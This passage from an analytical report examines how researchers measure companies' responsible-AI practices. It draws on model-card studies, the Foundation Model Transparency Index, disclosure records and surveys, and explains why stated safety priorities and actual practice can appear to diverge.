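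The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running study of software security, also relies on outside assessors. They interview the people who run a company's security programme and record which of more than 100 listed activities they observe. A similar list for AI could distinguish between evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring far better than a questionnaire sent to executives. But companies choose to join BSIMM, so its averages describe companies that care enough about security to let assessors in.

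Outside scoring can also distort trends, because interviewers may become stricter over the years as their idea of good practice changes. Researchers can check for this by having new interviewers rescore some recordings from the first wave.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

Researchers can also look at what developers have published, without surveying anyone. Hugging Face is a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists share AI models, and its guidelines encourage them to attach a model card.

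*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. About 43% of them (32,111) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so users usually downloaded a model that had one.

Many of the model cards said little about safety. A keyword search found a section on training in 74% of them, but a section on limitations in only 17% and on evaluation in 15%. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

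Liang and colleagues also found that most model card sections were becoming less common, while sections on training and environmental impact were becoming more common. However, about 85% of the environmental sections came from tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. A survey would count the developers using these tools as having adopted a documentation practice, which is true in a sense, but many may not have noticed that their cards included the section.

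Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* with 461,181 cards from July 2024. They searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, and found them in 14% of cards, down from 17% in the 2022 data.

About 85% of the risk sections had no real information on risk, mostly because the developer had left the default template unfilled. Only 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, had any. This is the closest thing in this literature to a large validation study, because a "Risks" heading is like a ticked box on a survey, and the text under it shows whether the tick was justified.

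The share of cards with real risk information fell steeply from at least 13% in 2022. The number of such cards more than doubled, from about 4,200 to 9,668, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold. More developers were describing risks, but many more were uploading models without doing so.

Many of the newer models are probably slightly altered copies of older ones. Rao and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the decline, because developers reuse the original card. A copied warning can still help readers if the new model has the same faults, but it isn't evidence that anyone tested the new model.

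A more recent count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), covers 97,940 Hugging Face models, all with more than 100 downloads. It used a tool that turns each model's public information into a standard inventory. The tool found documented limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%.

The tool found no statements of intended use, which can't be right. *Learning From the Best* (2026) checked 18 popular cards and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. One of the 12, the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion, has a section on intended use. The tool probably failed to recognise such sections, and it may have missed some on limitations too.

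*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 model cards on how fully they covered each subject. More than 90% included evaluation metrics, and roughly 60% covered uses the model isn't meant for. Coverage of safety was often thin.

| Cards or models | Date | What the researchers looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32,111 cards | October 2022 | Limitations section | 17% |
| Cards of the 100 most downloaded models | October 2022 | Limitations section | 39% |
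| All 461,181 cards | July 2024 | Any section on risks or limitations | 14% |
| The same 461,181 cards | July 2024 | Such a section with real content | 2% |
| 100 cards of varied models | 2025 | Uses the model isn't meant for | about 60% |
| 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | 2026 | Limitations, as found by a tool | 17% |
| 18 popular cards | 2026 | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |

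Only the 2022 and 2024 counts of all cards can reasonably be read as a trend, because Rao and colleagues applied the same search to both. The matching 17% figures from 2022 and 2026 come from different sets of models and different software. Most, and perhaps all, of the apparent rise in documentation from 14% in 2024 to 60% in 2025 comes from a change of sample and definition.

These counts also miss most deployers. The retailer bought its chatbot from an AI company and has no model to upload. Even if it wrote a thorough model card for its staff, researchers searching Hugging Face would never see it. The counts are better evidence about people who share models, including hobbyists, than about companies that provide AI to customers.

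### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score the largest AI developers on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, presents these figures as a trend under the heading "AI companies grew less transparent this year".

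Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, also describe a decline, but their account of the method shows how much else changed:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | New set of 100 |
| Source of information | Researchers searched public material | Companies submitted reports | Researchers gathered information for 6 companies; the rest submitted reports |

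Between 2023 and 2024 the indicators stayed the same, but the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 indicators. This made the companies more transparent, but it doesn't show that they changed how they build or test models. For example, several gained points by stating that they don't use human labour to create training data.

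In 2025 the researchers redesigned the indicators. They merged the groups on risks, limitations and trustworthiness, and asked for the specific risks a developer had considered instead of a description of several risks. They also added indicators on evaluation by outsiders. A company that published the same material in both years could therefore get a different score.

The set of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were new in 2025, and all scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 45. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so the six that didn't also lowered the average.

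Comparing the same companies across both years removes the effect of newcomers. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell between 2024 and 2025: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Meta and Mistral account for 71% of the total fall. The new indicators could easily explain the declines of 2 to 6 points, but a change of wording seems unlikely to explain Mistral's 37-point fall.

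The most convincing evidence of decline comes from specific disclosures that companies stopped making. In 2024 the developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it didn't. A table of such cases, limited to questions that appeared in both years, would measure change much better than the average score. It would also show whether companies were disclosing less about safety tests or only about topics such as energy and training data.

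The index measures disclosure, which can change independently of practice. A developer could double its red-teaming but publish less about it, perhaps because the results would help attackers or competitors. A developer could also disclose more without improving its practice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to report language model evaluations, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a complete report as evidence of a good evaluation. For example, a developer could fill in every field for a test too easy to reveal any problems.

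### What 2,972 companies disclose

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) has the largest set of records on companies in general, covering 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The companies were chosen mainly for their size and for the risks AI poses to workers in their industry. Of these, 43.7% publicly say they have an AI strategy and 40% report oversight of AI by the board or a committee. Only 12.4% report a policy to ensure human oversight of their AI systems, and 72% report no impact assessment of any kind for AI.

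A language model read the companies' annual reports, policies and websites and filled in a standard questionnaire for each company. The researchers told it to record only what a document clearly stated. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and the researchers then invited the companies to correct or add to the results. When a document was vague, they recorded "insufficient information" instead of assuming the company did nothing.

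Their conclusions are sometimes less careful. The foreword says the systems and frameworks needed to introduce AI ethically are lacking, but the data can only show that few companies describe such systems in public.

The difference between having a policy and publishing it matters a lot for human oversight. Suppose 37% of these companies have a policy, which is the Australian figure for human intervention. Researchers would then find policies at 12.4% of the companies if about a third of those with a policy published it. They would also find 12.4% if the true share were close to that and nearly every company with a policy published it. The disclosures alone are consistent with both.

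Companies have ordinary reasons not to publish. A bank may keep its red-teaming results private because they describe unfixed weaknesses. The retailer may see no reason to tell shareholders about 500 questions on refunds. Winecoff and Bogen point out that companies may never release complete internal documentation, and that public documents can leave out important details found in the internal ones.

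Changes in how many companies publish their policies can also create a false trend. If the share of companies with an oversight policy stayed at 37% while the share of those that publish it rose from a third to two-thirds, the share of all companies with a published policy would double from 12% to 25%. New reporting laws or pressure from investors could easily cause this, and might also make executives less willing to answer "no" in a survey. The survey and the public records would then both show growth and seem to confirm each other, even if no company had changed what it does.

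To rule out a change in how reliable survey answers are, someone has to check the records of a random sample of companies. An auditor could ask each company, under a confidentiality agreement, for the test results, monitoring logs and red-teaming reports for one AI system, and publish only the totals. Even 100 companies per wave would be enough to show whether answers in larger surveys were becoming much more or less reliable.

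## Why stated priorities and practice differ

Even if auditors confirmed every survey answer, some organisations would still call a risk relevant and report doing nothing about it. The share of respondents who do this is the gap between priority and practice. People often cite this gap as a sign that safety practice has stalled, but publishers usually report only the share of respondents who call a risk relevant and the share who act on it, leaving readers to subtract the second from the first.

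### What two percentages can show

If 74% of respondents call inaccuracy a relevant risk and 50% are working to reduce it, subtraction suggests that 24% see the risk and do nothing about it. That is right only if everyone working to reduce inaccuracy also calls it relevant. A retailer that fixed its chatbot's errors last year, and still tests for them, may no longer consider inaccuracy a relevant risk. In the extreme case, all 26% who don't call the risk relevant are working to reduce it. Then only 24% of respondents both see the risk and act on it, while 50% see it and do nothing.

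If R is the share who call a risk relevant and M is the share who act on it, the limits are

max(0, R − M) ≤ gap ≤ min(R, 1 − M)

The 74% comes from the second wave of the AI trust survey by McKinsey and Stanford HAI, but the actual share working on inaccuracy was 71%. The table uses figures from Stanford HAI to apply the formula to the five risks that respondents most often called relevant.

| Risk | Relevant | Acting on it | Smallest possible gap | Largest possible gap | R − M in the first wave |
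|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3% | 29% | 5 points |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11% | 39% | 13 points |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10% | 47% | 13 points |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10% | 54% | 14 points |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 11% | 51% | 19 points |

The true gaps are probably nearer the low end, because organisations mostly work on risks they consider relevant, but the published figures can't confirm this. The privacy figures would be possible even if every organisation that considers the risk relevant ignored it.

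A cross-tabulation, which counts the respondents who gave each combination of answers, would show the size of the gap. The publishers already have the data and would need to report only one more number per risk, the share of respondents who both called it relevant and acted on it. If that share were 65% for inaccuracy, the gap would be 74 − 65, or 9% of respondents. Survey designers can also ask about mitigation only for the risks that a respondent has called relevant, so that subtracting one percentage from the other gives the exact gap.

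McKinsey writes that mitigation lags behind awareness for nearly every risk, and suggests that awareness is growing faster than organisations are putting controls in place. The data fit the first claim but not the second, because the difference between the two percentages shrank from the first wave to the second for all five risks. Of the 13 risks included in both waves, the average number that an organisation called relevant fell from about 4.9 to 4.7, while the number it acted on barely changed.

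A shrinking difference doesn't always mean progress, though. For intellectual property, the difference fell from 19 points to 11, mostly because fewer respondents called the risk relevant. The share acting on the risk rose by only two points.

The less common risks are harder to compare because the index's two editions report different first-wave figures for them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives first-wave mitigation shares of 26% for fairness, 31% for explainability and 29% for organisational reputation. In the 2026 edition's chart, the same three numbers appear beside different risks, probably because someone sorted the mitigation bars by size without moving the labels. If so, the apparent drop in fairness work from 29% to 22% was actually in reputation work, and fairness fell only from 26% to 23%, which could easily be chance.

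### When a gap is reasonable

A company can sensibly call a risk relevant and do nothing about it. Suppose the imaginary furniture retailer knows that its chatbot sometimes gets customs duties wrong. Ten customers a year ask about them, and each mistake costs about £50 to fix. A £5,000 test would be a waste of money, so the retailer would tick "relevant" but leave "mitigating" blank.

This defence is weaker when the harm falls on other people. If the chatbot gives out a customer's address, the customer may suffer much more than the retailer, so a gap that makes sense to the company can still be a problem for others. Asking how much harm a risk could do, and to whom, would help to separate these cases.

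Organizations can also respond to a risk by limiting how they use AI. In the second wave, 44% of respondents considered unintended actions by AI systems relevant, and at most 29% were working to mitigate them. But 62% named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to fully scaling AI agents. A retailer that doesn't let its chatbot issue refunds, because the chatbot might refund the wrong orders, has dealt with that risk quite well, but its manager may not count this as mitigation.

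The gap between awareness and action can also widen while practice improves. If the share of companies aware of a risk rises from 50% to 70% and the share acting on it rises from 40% to 50%, the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. Anyone who used the gap to measure a stall would report a setback, even though more companies were acting on the risk.

Something like this may have happened in a second wave of the survey that Reuel and colleagues described in 2024. Stanford researchers and the consulting firm Accenture surveyed 1,500 organisations in January and February 2025. Stanford HAI reports that organisational maturity, which includes leaders' support and risk processes, advanced notably, while operational maturity, which includes safeguards such as adversarial testing, lagged behind. It interprets this as a disconnect between commitments and technical work.

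Respondents also worried about more risks in 2025 than in 2024. Adding up the shares for the 11 risks in the index's chart gives an average of 3.7 relevant risks per organisation in 2024 and 4.8 in 2025. The share concerned about compliance rose from 29% to 56%. Under this survey's scoring, recognising another risk can lower an organisation's operational score, so some of the lag probably comes from greater awareness. Rescoring both waves on a fixed list of safeguards would show how much.

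### Priorities are free to state

The simplest explanation for the remaining gap is that people can call safety a priority without having to act on it. In the 2025 Accenture survey, 64% of respondents leaned towards "safety first" over "innovate first, regulate later", and 58% leaned towards exploring AI agents with minimal supervision, so at least 22% must have leaned towards both. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can explore such agents in a locked-down test environment, but choosing "safety first" didn't commit anyone to a budget or a delayed launch.

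If practice lags because time and money are limited, it should lag most where they are scarcest, and interview studies suggest that it does. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups had more trouble than large technology companies getting support for responsible AI work. They also describe practitioners who had time only for surface-level bias checks and said they would have gone deeper with more time. In the AI trust survey, 48% of respondents named resource or budget constraints as a main obstacle, up from 45%, although a rise that small could be due to chance.

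A more direct survey question would be how many staff hours went into safety testing last quarter. This is harder to answer than a question about priorities, but the answers would show whether the stated priority received any resources.

### Owners without authority

Organizations may fail to act on their stated priorities because no one is responsible for the work. McKinsey reports that organizations with clear ownership of responsible AI, particularly by AI governance specialists or internal audit and ethics teams, average 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those where no function is accountable.

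The 2.6 average probably describes only the 22% of organisations that gave the job to governance specialists or to audit and ethics teams. It can't cover every organisation with an owner, because only 5% had no function in charge and the overall average would then have been close to 2.6 instead of 2.3. Organisations with any owner must have averaged about 2.3, which puts them about half a level above those without one, rather than 0.8.

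Even that difference is only a correlation. A company may do more safety work because it appointed an owner, or it may appoint one because there is already a programme to run. Large companies can more easily afford both. The low score also comes from only about 25 organisations. With a panel survey, researchers could compare companies' practices before and after they appoint an owner with those of similar companies that don't.

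A missing owner can't explain most of the gap. At least 11% of respondents saw cybersecurity as a relevant AI risk but weren't mitigating it. Even if every organisation without an owner were in that group, more than half of the group would still have had an owner.

Interviews suggest that many people responsible for AI ethics lack the power to change anything. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies in the United States for *Minimum Viable Ethics*. One participant's team had its own product managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find product teams willing to work with it. Those that agreed often had a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare. Help may therefore go mostly to the most careful teams and never reach the riskiest products.

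Sixteen of the 26 participants talked about the need to build relationships with product teams, partly to find out what those teams were planning. A company could truthfully tell McKinsey that it has an AI governance function even if that function learns about launches only through personal contacts on product teams.

Ahlawat and colleagues also found that ethics staff made progress by presenting their work as legal compliance or quality assurance. That would help explain why 71% of organisations work on inaccuracy, which product managers would recognise as a defect. Concerns that fit neither description, such as whether a company should build a product at all, get less attention.

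### Managers who reward speed

An engineer may be responsible for testing, know how to do it and still skip it because her bonus depends on meeting a launch deadline. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners about this kind of problem. The most common difficulties were a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs over performance, and incentives that didn't match the goals of the work. Companies tended to act only in response to outside pressure. At a workshop on the early results, participants recommended letting people at several levels of a company veto a launch.

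Three years later, Ahlawat and colleagues still heard about ethics staff and product teams clashing over features and deployment dates. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 papers, including the study by Rakova and colleagues. More than 120 of the papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

The company survey results seem to contradict this. Only 14% of respondents in the second wave of the AI trust survey named a lack of executive support as a main obstacle, down from 16% in the first. The 2025 AI Index interpreted the 16% figure as an encouraging sign that leaders were supportive.

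The difference probably depends largely on who answers. The trust survey went to business leaders and people responsible for AI governance or investment, who aren't likely to name themselves as the obstacle. Nearly half of them blamed resources or budgets, a problem an engineer might describe as a lack of executive support. The interview studies may have the opposite bias. Both Rakova and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues spoke mainly to people who work on responsible AI, and most specialists think their own field deserves more money. Neither study set out to interview people such as product managers who had turned down a fairness audit, possibly for good reason.

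The best sign that incentives matter comes from companies that changed them. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which some practitioners kept doing laborious documentation work because good documentation had become part of their performance targets. This evidence comes from interviews, so it shows how an incentive can work but not how large its effect is. A company could measure the effect by adding such a target for half its teams, chosen at random.

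### Skills and tools

Respondents to the AI trust survey named knowledge and training gaps more often than any other obstacle to responsible AI. The share naming them rose from 51% to 59%, an increase of 8 points with a 95% interval of about 2 to 14. McKinsey describes these respondents as citing the "primary barrier", but the shares for all the obstacles add up to well over 200%, so people could choose several, and the 59% includes everyone who chose this one.

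The share of organisations working on inaccuracy rose by 16 percentage points between the same two waves, even as the skills shortage worsened. If the shortage were holding practice back, its worsening should have slowed this work. Companies may discover what they don't know only when they begin the work, which may also explain their complaints about toolkits.

A lack of skills seems to affect how well the work is done more clearly than whether it is done. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding which ones suited their model. Others tried to remove bias by deleting data on people's sex, which often fails because other data can reveal it. Surveys would count both groups as having adopted a fairness practice. More than 120 of the papers in the review report that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lack the expertise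 for it.

Tools that don't fit the product may be another cause. More than 100 of the papers found that policies, guidelines or software were too general for practitioners' work. Many fairness toolkits, for instance, check a model's predictions but don't help a team that is still choosing its data. Standard toolkits also offer little for chatbots, which can do harm through their tone or over a long conversation.

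Researchers have begun to design tools with the people who will use them, and 19 of the 161 papers propose tools for a particular product, industry or stage of development. Practitioners like some of these tools, but that doesn't show that poor tools had kept their teams from testing. To find out, researchers would have to give a new tool to some teams and not to others, then compare how many tests each group runs. Only two of the 161 papers include controlled experiments of any kind.

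### Leaving it to the supplier

A company that buys its AI may think that safety is the seller's job. In the 2025 Accenture survey, about 53% of respondents leaned towards the view that the companies that provide the underlying models are responsible for the risks of generative AI, while the other 47% leaned towards the view that the users are.

Suppliers can't do all the work, because they don't know how each customer will use the model. The AI company that sold the retailer its chatbot can test whether the model insults people, but it doesn't have the retailer's refund policy or its 500 old customer questions. The retailer may know little about how the supplier trained or tested the model. Deng and colleagues report that this division of knowledge makes it unclear who is responsible, though they found relatively few studies of it.

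The explanation is plausible but almost untested. The Accenture survey also asked about safety measures, so its data could show whether organisations that hold suppliers responsible do less themselves. Even a strong correlation would leave the direction of cause unclear, because managers who haven't done any testing have a motive to say it is someone else's job.

Weak authority and time pressure are more convincing than the other explanations, at least in technology companies, because interviewers have recorded enough specific cases of them. Nobody yet knows how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. The trust survey's results on obstacles combine responses from organisations that see a risk and don't act on it with responses from companies that have mature programmes and want better ones. It would be more useful to ask respondents why they aren't mitigating a specific risk they have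 called relevant.

### Testing stated plans

A repeated survey can test stated intentions more directly than stated priorities, because a plan has a deadline. Researchers ask in one wave whether an organisation plans to do something within a year, then ask in the next wave whether it did.

McKinsey's general survey allows a comparison of expected and reported changes in staffing. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the next year. In 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 14% reported such a reduction. Similarly, 13% had expected AI to increase their workforce, and 8% reported that it had. The share reporting little or no change was 66%, compared with the 43% who had expected it. Respondents seem to have overestimated change in both directions.

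The second survey came about ten and a half months after the first, so a few of the expected cuts may have happened too late to count. A change in the sample is a less likely explanation, because the 552 people who answered both times showed the same pattern. McKinsey could use their answers to work out how many of those who predicted cuts later reported them, but it hasn't published that figure. Some of the 14% may have expected no cuts.

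Here is how the same test could work for red-teaming, with invented results for a panel of 200 firms:

| Answer in wave one | Firms | Firms that red-team in wave two |
|---|---|---|
| We do it now | 60 | 40 |
| We plan to within 12 months | 40 | 20 |
| We have no plans | 100 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 65 |

Half of the firms that planned to start red-teaming did so, compared with 5% of those without a plan, so plans helped predict which firms would start. Surveys of two separate samples would show only that 20% of firms planned to start and that the share red-teaming then rose from 30% to 32.5%. The rise was small because 20 firms stopped red-teaming, which offset most of the new starts. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that firms had carried out just an eighth of their plans.

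The Australian index, the closest existing test for safety practices, has this weakness. Organisations planned an average of 8.0 new practices in 2024, but the 2025 sample had carried out an average of only 0.1 more than the previous sample. If organisations never dropped a practice, they carried out almost none of the new ones they had planned.

Australian organisations probably dropped some of their practices. For the six practices in the UK cyber security panel's table, 17% to 37% of organisations that had a practice reported a year later that they no longer had it. At those rates, the average Australian organisation would have dropped 2.0 to 4.4 of its 12 practices and started 2.1 to 4.5 others. If organisations had planned all the new ones, they would have carried out 27% to 57% of their plans. The flat average is therefore consistent with organisations ignoring nearly all their plans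 or carrying out more than half of them. Fifth Quadrant could find out which by asking organisations from an earlier wave whether they adopted the practices they had planned.

Spending would be even easier to check. Both waves of the AI trust survey asked how much organisations expected to invest in responsible AI over the following year. The 2025 edition of the AI Index sometimes describes these amounts as money companies "invest", though they were only plans. If the next wave also asks what each organisation spent in the past year, the publishers can compare the answers with the earlier forecasts for companies of the same size. For any company that took part both times, they can compare its spending with its own forecast.
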